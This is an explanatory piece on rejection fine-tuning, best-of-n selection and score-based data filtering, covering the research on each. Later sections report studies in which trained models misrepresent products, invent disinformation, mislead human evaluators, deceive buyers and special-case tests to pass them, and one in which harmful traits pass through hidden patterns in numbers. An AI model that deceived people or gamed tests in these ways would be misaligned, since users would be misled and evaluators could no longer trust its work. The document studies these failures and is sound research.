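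DeepSeek used rejection fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). After the first stage, it sampled several answers per prompt and kept only the correct ones. It checked some answers with fixed rules and had another model compare the others with a reference answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.

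DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, so the filter selected for style as well as correctness. For an earlier stage, annotators rewrote the model's reasoning in a conversational style, and the model began using "I" more often. DeepSeek did this because users found such reasoning more engaging, but it warns that the style may "elicit unwarranted trust".

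### The filter in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a standard recipe of fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation, with no separate rejection stage. In the last stage, a student model writes its own answers, and training moves its next-word probabilities towards a teacher's. The student is therefore corrected at every word, whereas a filter only accepts or rejects whole answers.

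DeepSeek has changed how it combines separate expert models, trained for fields such as mathematics and programming, into a single model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the final model learned from the experts' answers after rejection sampling had removed the poor ones. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the final model learns from more than ten experts by on-policy distillation instead. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) with two.

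Rejection fine-tuning is still common in other parts of the process. *MintAct* (2026) uses it to merge specialist models that operate phones, computers and websites, keeping about 90,000 attempts that an AI judge considered successful. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four answers per question, and about a million answers pass the filter. The team trains a fresh copy of the model on these answers, and the second stage starts from that copy. *Marathoner* (2026) trains a model with 9 billion parameters on 40,820 successful attempts by a teacher model, the much larger Kimi K3.

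The benefit of a rejection stage can depend on how good the model already is. When *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) left the stage out of a longer training process, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 37.1 percent instead of 42.8. A model with 27 billion parameters, which had started at 79.0 percent and so had fewer failures to filter out, lost only 0.8 points.

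Filtering individual steps instead of whole attempts can also save useful parts of failed attempts. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix software bugs. Discarding failed attempts improved its success rate by 2.4 percent. Keeping them, but not training on the steps that an AI critic judged wrong, improved it by 3.7 percent. The wrong steps stayed in the context, so the model could learn how to recover from them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports repeating the correct attempts at the end of fine-tuning, similar to how AlphaStar left the strongest players until last.

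### How far best-of-n moves a model

Choosing the best of several answers changes the probabilities of all of them, and mathematicians can limit the total change. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the answers that best-of-n selects, of log(new probability / old probability). They prove that

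divergence ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. With n = 4, the limit is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636.

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by score and placing them on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the original model's answers are equally likely to fall anywhere on it. The best of n answers has density n·u^(n−1) at position u, compared with 1 for a single answer. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over best-of-n answers, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

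The best of n answers beats one more answer drawn the same way with probability n/(n+1), because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. Ties can only lower this probability.

| Answers sampled | Limit on divergence | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which many researchers had treated as the exact divergence, can be wrong. Their counterexample has two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. The best of four samples is then good 15 times in 16, and the divergence is 0.46. However many answers we sample, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when n is not too large and each possible answer is very improbable, as is usually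 true of long texts.

These figures describe a single round. If a model imitated its selected answers perfectly, choosing the best of four again in a second round would be equivalent to choosing the best of 16 from the original model. Repeated rounds like Meta's can therefore change a model much more than you would expect from the number of samples per round.

One trait can change a lot even when the total change is limited. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers contain a false claim, and the reward model always scores these higher because they sound more confident. The highest-scored of four answers then contains a false claim if any of the four does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. A second round would raise this to 81 percent. If the reward model always scored answers without false claims higher, the first round would instead lower the share with false claims to 0.01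 percent.

### Labelling bad text instead of removing it

The alternative is to keep poorly scored text and label it as poor. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on about 3.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In one task, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, defined as rude or disrespectful language that might drive people out of a discussion. The researchers then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence based on its score. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker, much as a user prompts a Decision Transformer with a high return.

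On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier gave ordinary models' text an average toxicity of 0.0141 and the labelled model's text 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues also tried to keep models from revealing personal information and to make them follow a style guide for Python code. On all three tasks, conditioning gave the best or one of the best compromises between following preferences and general ability. Filtering followed the preferences nearly as well, and better on the style guide, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the tasks. Weighting text by its reward or advantage improved behaviour only slightly and lowered ability significantly.

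On a test of writing working programs, however, filtering did as well as or better than conditioning. Conditioning also made the generated text somewhat less varied. All the models remained vulnerable to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and ten rounds of searching for such prompts did not reach a limit.

Labels worked better when they were used from the start of pretraining. On personal information, labels throughout pretraining gave a score of 0.0013, where lower is better. Adding them only for the second half gave 0.0018, and adding them later still gave a worse score. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is easier for a model to learn good behaviour from the start than to unlearn bad behaviour. Their models were very small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

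Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) tested related methods on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after further training on math problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The model trained on unaltered web text complied 38.8 percent of the time. Training only on the safest text raised the rate to 43.8 percent, perhaps because the model had never seen how to respond to harmful material. Rewriting the harmful text with explanations, then adding refusals and moral lessons, lowered the rate in steps to 20.0 percent.

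Labeling harmful passages lowered the rate further, from 20.0 to about 8 percent. The team scattered a warning marker through these passages and, when generating text, could discard the continuations most likely to produce it. A model trained with the markers only in fine-tuning had a rate of about 30 percent. Comparing the two models probably overstates the effect of early labels, because the model with the lower rate also seems to have been trained on the rewritten text. The drop from 20.0 percent is a better estimate of what the labels added.

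Models can also be trained with labels that don't rate quality. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models that see the web address of each document during training. Prompting these models with Wikipedia's address made their output less toxic, and the effect was stronger than with an ordinary model given the same address. But the address leads a model to imitate Wikipedia's choice of topics and whatever else sets its writers apart, as well as its style.

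Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, extended Korbak and colleagues' two labels to 844, each describing a feature of the coming text. They explain the appeal with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, it has to infer the source from the text so far:

p(next word) = Σ p(next word | text, source) · p(source | text)

where the sum runs over the two sources. Whoever writes the text therefore controls the second factor, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the model towards writing like Reddit. With the source as an input, the second factor drops out.

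Castillo and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model receives the labels through a separate channel that the text cannot overwrite. The labels changed its writing more strongly than common methods changed a comparable model, and they kept most of their effect when other parts of the prompt worked against them. The model scored slightly lower on most standard tests, which the researchers attribute to repeating the training data nearly ten times. Having many labels also eases the problem that π0.7's single quality score left unresolved, because a user can ask for one property without everything else associated with "good".

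### Whose judgement the score contains

Unlike a chess rating, which is calculated from game results, an answer's score depends on who is judging. Meta's comparisons came from people following its guidelines, and the company excluded every case in which an annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. The helpfulness model's scores matched annotators' preferences in 81 percent of the comparisons they found clearest and 55 percent of those they found closest, where chance would give 50 percent. The score is therefore least accurate when it is used to select the best of several similar answers.

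Language models often score the answers. Maini and colleagues had AI models assign safety scores using a written scale. For tasks without a checkable answer, *DeepSeek-V4* has the model being trained also judge the answers against written criteria, with only a small set of human annotations. A model used as a judge could miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers.

Quality filters for pretraining data can favour some groups of writers without anyone intending it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, a classifier that gave high scores to web pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. They applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, were more likely to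 be rated high quality. The scores did not track factual reliability or literary prizes, so better writing alone does not explain the differences.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked nine trained models multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models without human feedback answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate views. Models tuned on human feedback answered more like liberal, wealthier and better-educated people, who resembled the crowdworkers OpenAI had described in an earlier paper. One tuned model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Like the low-temperature chess model, it turned a majority view within some groups into a near certainty.

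The models' resemblance to crowdworkers suggests, but does not prove, that the workers' opinions entered the models along with their judgement of quality. The companies also chose the guidelines and the example answers, and the study could not vary these factors one at a time.

Newer tests support parts of both findings. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matching texts in African American English and in the standard English of white Americans. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on the African American English texts, and frequently gave them lower scores. The concern about school newspapers therefore also applies to fine-tuning, where a low score can remove an answer altogether.

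In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. People, often including Democrats, saw a left-wing slant in most models' answers. The study measures how readers perceive the answers, which can differ from how well the answers match any group's opinions.

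Poll questions may also be an unreliable measure of a model's values. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent cultural preferences changed with the format of the question, and that agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict agreement on others. These findings weaken precise claims about which group a model resembles, but they don't affect the results on school newspapers or dialects, which concern the scores themselves.

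### What a correctness filter does to "I don't know"

Fine-tuning a model only on correct answers can change how honest it is about what it does not know, even if the answers are sums checked against a key, which seems to avoid disputes over taste.

Suppose a model is given 40 questions it cannot answer. It responds "I don't know" to 20 and guesses on the other 20, getting five right by chance. A correctness filter discards the 15 wrong guesses and all 20 abstentions, because "I don't know" never matches the answer key. The five remaining examples all show the model guessing when it did not know the answer.

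| On 40 similar questions | Before training | After exact imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I don't know" | 20 | 0 |
| Guesses right | 5 | 10 |
| Guesses wrong | 15 | 30 |

The success rate doubles, and so does the number of false statements. The abstentions would disappear however common they had been before.

A real model would probably change less than this. It may have seen abstentions in other training data, and the lucky guesses have less influence if most of the examples come from questions it can answer. Training on the five guesses also teaches the model five facts, but only the habit of guessing carries over to new questions.

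Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Most of the influential tests they examined grade this way. A developer who selects models by such scores therefore favours models that guess, even if no training step filters answers for correctness.

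Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to make the penalty match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, so a guess with a 25 percent chance of success loses half a point on average. A model that maximises its average score should abstain.

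Changing the score may not be enough for rejection fine-tuning, because the filter ranks guesses by their individual results instead of their average, which favors lucky guesses, as in the Decision Transformer's lottery. Suppose the designers use this score with t = 0.5, sample four answers to each of the 40 questions and keep the highest-scored one. A lucky guess scores 1 and an abstention scores 0. Each answer has a 12.5 percent chance of being a lucky guess, so at least one of the four is lucky 41 percent of the time. The best of four is therefore a guess in about 43 percent of cases, including the rare ones in which all four answers are wrong guesses. With 16 samples, that share rises to 88 percent.

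Designers can solve this problem by looking at all the samples for a question. If the model gives the right answer in only a few of 16 attempts, they can discard those lucky answers and train it to say that it does not know. Meta used a similar method for a later model, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta had the model answer factual questions repeatedly and wrote refusals for the ones the model kept getting wrong. The risk is that the model will also decline questions it could have answered. A filter that accepted every abstention would not discourage this, so the score has to reward correct answers as well as caution.

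Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with its AA-Omniscience test. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained. By this measure, the model in the example would score 15 out of 35, or 43 percent, before the correctness filter and 100 percent after it.

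| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | not stated | 4% |

The firm published the first figure in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the others in October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* The figures show that a leading model need not guess most of the time when it lacks an answer, but they do not explain why some models do. The companies may differ in their filters, rewards for abstaining, example answers or instructions to the model. To isolate the effect of a correctness filter, researchers would have to train the same model with and without one and check how often each version declines questions it could have answered.

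## Messages selected for winning an audience

A sales pitch can't be checked against a correct answer, but a writer can produce several and keep whichever people prefer, which makes the audience's choice the skill score. In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title refers to "competitive success achieved at the cost of alignment", El and Zou (2025) tested how this affects honesty. They trained language models on messages that had won over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and found that false claims and other misconduct usually became more common.

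The two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. For each source text, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people each picked one. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

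One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the message that most of the audience chose. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. Unlike a vote, a comment can show which part of a pitch worked.

El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models compete on 1,024 new source texts per task. The first table gives the trained model's win percentage minus the 50 percent expected if the models were equal.

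| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winners only | +0.1 | +2.4 | +5.4 |
| Qwen, winners and comments | +0.5 | +3.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama, winners only | +6.3 | +4.2 | +2.8 |
| Llama, winners and comments | +5.9 | +4.9 | +2.4 |

Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of misconduct. The second table gives three figures for each model, which are the percentages of messages flagged before training, after training on winners only, and after training on winners and comments.

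| Misconduct | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91 / 1.43 / 1.27 | 2.28 / 2.41 / 2.60 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70 / 6.97 / 7.23 | 5.08 / 6.41 / 6.41 |
| Populism (elections) | 26.69 / 30.01 / 29.87 | 23.02 / 24.45 / 24.97 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66 / 3.97 / 4.79 | 7.78 / 6.64 / 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60 / 1.69 / 1.86 | 0.98 / 1.24 / 1.37 |

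Misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training even though they won more often.

Many of the increases are small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 percent, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 15. If we treat the messages as independent, the only increase clearly too large to be due to chance is in Qwen's social media disinformation, which rose from about 17 posts to 41 or 49. The next clearest change is a fall in Llama's social media disinformation. The 18 comparisons that changed in the same direction are also some evidence, but they overlap, since both methods learned from the audience's choices and some kinds of misconduct come from the same messages. El and Zou averaged three rounds of judging, which shows how consistent the judge is but not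 how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

### The abstract's pairs of figures

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the tables these figures come from different training methods. When Llama was trained only on winning messages, its sales rose by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7 percent. Training with comments produced the 14.0 percent rise, along with a 5.9 point gain in sales.

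The election figures combine results from two models. The 4.9 percent gain in vote share comes from Llama trained with comments, while the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation and the 12.5 percent rise in populism come from Qwen trained on winners only. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2 percent and its populism by 8.5 percent, so using Qwen's figures understates the first rise and overstates the second. The social media figures, a 7.5 percent gain with 188.6 percent more disinformation, come from one model and one method.

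The two figures in each pair also use different units. The gains are percentage points above an even split, while the increases in misconduct are percentages of a baseline rate that is often tiny. In percentage points, training Llama with comments raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, misrepresentation would explain only 0.3 points of the gain in sales. By the judge's count, then, nearly all of that gain came from something else, perhaps a livelier style.

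### Real customers, simulated customers and the judge

El and Zou also tested this version of Llama on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, very close to the 55.9 percent in simulation. If people had chosen at random, a result this uneven would occur about once in 6,400 experiments. That estimate assumes the choices were independent, but many came from the same people or concerned the same products, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

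People in the test liked the trained model's pitches, but too few of the pitches were misleading to show whether people liked false ones. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6 percent, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. El and Zou add that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which could make training on their choices less harmful than training on a simulation.

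The results also depend on who is in the simulated audience. When El and Zou replaced the character sketches with profiles giving age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, the trained models still won more often, but misconduct rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism rose every time. Election disinformation was unchanged on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

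The judge's questions were narrow. It counted a message as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source. This test catches a post that raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from 78 to 80, but it misses any falsehood without a number and wrongly flags true figures from elsewhere. To detect populism, the judge looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which indicate a message's political style more than its honesty.

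Human checkers agreed with the judge on 18 of 20 examples for four kinds of misconduct and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. These samples are too small to validate a search for rare faults. Suppose 1 percent of pitches are misleading and the judge flags all of them, but also flags 1 percent of the honest ones. About half of its flags would be wrong, yet a check of ten honest pitches would usually find no errors.

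### How often a false message has to win

By the covariance identity, selecting winners makes false messages more common only if they win more often than honest ones. With two messages per contest, we can work out the size of the effect. Let f be the share of messages that are false, and q the probability that a false message beats an honest one. The winner is false if both messages are false, or if one is false and wins:

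new share = f² + 2f(1 − f)·q

If q is one half, the share stays at f. Even if false messages always win, a rare kind of falsehood becomes just under twice as common.

If we assume that the models imitated the winners exactly, we can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how often misleading messages beat honest ones. For Qwen's sales pitches trained on winners only, the rise from 0.91 to 1.43 percent implies that misleading pitches won about 79 percent of the time. The estimate is 53 percent for Llama's sales pitches and 42 percent for its social media posts, so invented numbers would have lost Llama votes on social media. Qwen's social media disinformation more than doubled, and selection from pairs can't produce an increase that large by itself. The excess may be due to chance, or fine-tuning may have made Qwen's numbers less accurate regardless of which posts it was trained on. Training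 another copy on randomly chosen messages would help distinguish these explanations.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) measure the covariance more directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They had one language model prosecute historical cases from London's Old Bailey court and another act as a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrications easier to identify. Across 8,800 trials, after adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt used, misrepresentation and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with belief in the defendant's guilt. Some honest tactics, including logical argument, were also associated with stronger belief.

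The researchers trained prosecutors by reinforcement learning, with the change in the juror's belief as almost the only reward. Fabrications against a stubborn juror rose from about one per trial to more than six. The same model served as juror and as judge of the tactics, so its quirks could affect both measurements.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study with real people. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, a filter much like El and Zou's, moved opinions only 0.26 points more than no such training, a difference that could be chance. Having a reward model choose the most promising of at least 12 replies at every turn added 2.32 points. The filter may have had little effect because a conversation can succeed whatever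 the model writes if the other person is easy to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate, so the covariance seems to have the same sign with a real audience.

### When the customer cannot check

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. In the main test, a customer asks a shopping assistant for a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The customer sees only the prices of three products. The assistant also sees a list of their features, which may be incomplete. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after training to please customers.

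| What the assistant's list says | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An older model, Llama-2-7B, changed in much the same way. Liang and colleagues also compared each claim with the model's own estimate of whether it was true, which they obtained from a separate multiple-choice question. Their "Bullshit Index" is

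1 − |correlation between the model's estimate and its claim|

so it is 0 when claims follow the estimates perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model had not so much lost track of the truth as stopped reporting it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a different training method from El and Zou's filter. A simulated customer compared pairs of conversations before finding out whether the purchase was any good. The researchers then trained the assistant on these preferences with PPO, which learns from repeated rounds of new answers instead of a single selection, or with DPO, a simpler method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. Picking the better of two answers once could have raised the false-claim rate from 20.9 percent to 37 percent at most. To reach 84.5 percent, a filter would have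 to pick the best of about eight answers, even if a false claim won every time it appeared.

The setting also rewarded lying unusually well. The customer had asked for one feature, could not look it up and gave a rating before the product arrived. *RLHS* tests a remedy for the last of these conditions, which is to simulate the outcome of the purchase and show it to the customer before the rating. When customers rated immediately, their satisfaction rose during training but their actual benefit fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Both measures rose when customers saw the outcome first. A false claim that leads to a disappointing purchase now loses the comparison, so the same kind of training favours honesty.

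### Persuading an evaluator

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, had appeared to show that models learn to mislead human evaluators under ordinary training. It examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train models on people's preferences. The models either answered questions about long stories, arguing for one of two answers, or wrote short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program.

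After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but the work was correct hardly more often. On the stories, with a reward model built for the task, evaluators accepted 65.1 percent of wrong answers, up from 41.0 percent. On the programs, they accepted 47.9 percent of wrong answers, up from 29.6 percent. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled people far less.

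Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later inspected the code and described serious problems with it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training software had cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score arguments on how convincing they sounded.

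The critics reran one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle to learning. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Their rerun also does not settle the programming results, although the software had cut short about a third of the programming problems too.

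A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They say that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose because real evaluators lack the time to check long documents. If that defence holds, the experiment shows that training on approval can teach persuasion instead of accuracy when the judge, like the shopping assistant's customers, can't check the answer. This is a narrower conclusion than the original paper's title suggests.

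### Scoring deception directly

If a designer can measure deception, training can also push against it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, simulated a seller persuading a buyer to view a house with five known features. Another model estimated what the buyer believed about each feature. The deception score, called belief misalignment, is

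(final distance of beliefs from the truth − initial distance) / number of seller's messages

which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It can catch a seller who misleads without a direct lie, for example by leaving something out. Among five measures of deception, it agreed best with human ratings of 60 dialogues, with a correlation of 0.79.

| Version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
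|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained only for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained with PPO against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The last version was 77.6 percent less deceptive than the instruction-tuned model. Abdulhai and colleagues write that this did not significantly reduce performance, but the average task reward fell by a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. The filtered version, presumably trained on dialogues with low deception scores, kept its full task reward and was about half as deceptive as the instruction-tuned model. Much of the deception therefore seems not to have helped make the sale. Training only for task reward hardly changed deception, but it also failed to make the seller more successful, so it is a poor test of whether success leads to dishonesty.

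The researchers measured the improvement with the same score they had used as the training signal. A model trained to lower that score might learn forms of deception that the score misses, and the human raters judged dialogues from models that had not been trained this way.

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies on their prosecutors and found the trade-off hard to avoid. The best results came from telling the model which tactics were acceptable, fine-tuning it on a few honest examples and subtracting reward for dishonest tactics. Training models to recognise fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. A reward for persuasion alone gives a model no reason to avoid false claims, even when it can recognise them.

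## Correct answers that still teach cheating

Scoring deception helps only with deception the score can detect, and even a perfect detector might not solve the problem. In 2025 Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner tested something close to this by removing every cheating answer from a model's training data, and the model cheated more after training than before.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote short programs. Each problem came with a few test cases, one of which had a wrong expected result, so a correct program would fail it. A program could pass every test only by "special-casing", which means returning the wrong answer that the test expects for that input.

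The researchers told the model that it had to pass the tests to get any reward, even if that meant special-casing them. With this instruction, it cheated 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and used a second language model to find any remaining cheats. They also checked many solutions by hand and removed two or three cheats that the second model had missed. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning the model had written before it. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the instruction.

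The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. The researchers also trained models with the instruction left in, and on solutions that all involved cheating.

| Training solutions | Instruction to pass the tests | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | Left in | Fell |
| All honest | Removed | Rose, almost as high as in the next row |
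| All cheating | Left in | Rose |
| All cheating | Removed | Rose most |

The closeness of the two middle rows is less alarming than it looks, because a model trained on cheating solutions with the instruction left in can learn to cheat when told to rather than in general. With the instruction removed from both, cheating solutions taught more cheating than honest ones, as expected, but honest solutions surprisingly still increased cheating. Missed cheats are unlikely to explain this increase, because it also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and the researchers knew which one cheated.

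### What the filter left in

The filter checked the programs but not the reasoning behind them. Azarbal and colleagues later had a language model examine the reasoning in each honest solution. Half of the solutions mentioned a test case in their reasoning, 32 percent stated an aim to pass the tests, and 20 percent pointed out that a test was wrong. In one example, the model writing the solution considered working around the incorrect expectations before deciding to write the correct program first. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious. In a random sample of ten, the researchers judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

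An example with invented numbers shows how such reasoning could increase cheating. Suppose that, with the instruction, 60 percent of the model's reasoning focuses on the tests. It cheats 40 percent of the time after such reasoning and 10 percent of the time after any other kind. Overall, it cheats

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 28 percent

of the time. Removing the cheats leaves equal amounts of both kinds of reasoning (0.6 × 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36 each), so half the remaining solutions focus on the tests. These figures match the reported 28 percent and 50 percent.

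Suppose that, without the instruction, the model focuses on the tests only 10 percent of the time and cheats 13 percent of the time. Training on the honest solutions could make it focus on the tests 50 percent of the time. If each kind of reasoning still led to cheating as often as before, the model would now cheat 25 percent of the time. If the instruction stays in during training, however, the model already focuses on the tests 60 percent of the time, so training mainly teaches it to finish with an honest solution.

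A model that copied the honest solutions exactly would never cheat. The explanation therefore depends on training having changed how the model reasons more than what it does after reasoning. This is plausible with only 146 examples, because the model had already learned to make its answers follow from its reasoning.

The filter in this example reduced the focus on tests from 60 to 50 percent, as the covariance identity predicts. But the solutions came from a model under pressure to cheat, and even its honest solutions showed more of that pressure than the unprompted model's would have. A skill score that checks only results has the same weakness. Selecting a trader's profitable trades or a student's correct answers also selects the reasoning behind them and any other habits in the record.

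Azarbal and colleagues tested their explanation by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it. Training without the instruction raised GPT-4o's cheating above its starting rate but lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training. This fits the example, since a model that already thinks about the tests most of the time has little of that habit left to learn.

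Another possible explanation is that the filter removed the problems where cheating is most natural, leaving ones where even a model inclined to cheat would only talk about it. Sampling ten solutions per problem makes this less likely. Even if the model cheated on a problem 90 percent of the time, it would have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one honest solution in ten attempts.

The most direct test would be to delete the reasoning and train only on the programs. The researchers agreed this would be valuable but had not done it. They also doubted that this mechanism explains why leading models cheat. Their results do not show how much of the effect came from visible reasoning and how much from patterns that no reader would notice.

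### Preferences hidden in numbers

Such patterns can be enough to pass on a trait. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's unrelated output. They told a teacher that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a student on the lists. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often than it had before training. The researchers also passed on harmful behaviour, and used computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers.

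The effect usually requires the student and teacher to start from the same model. A short calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. A small training step that moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's changes the student's weights in the direction Jᵀ(JΔ). The overlap between this change and Δ is

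Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

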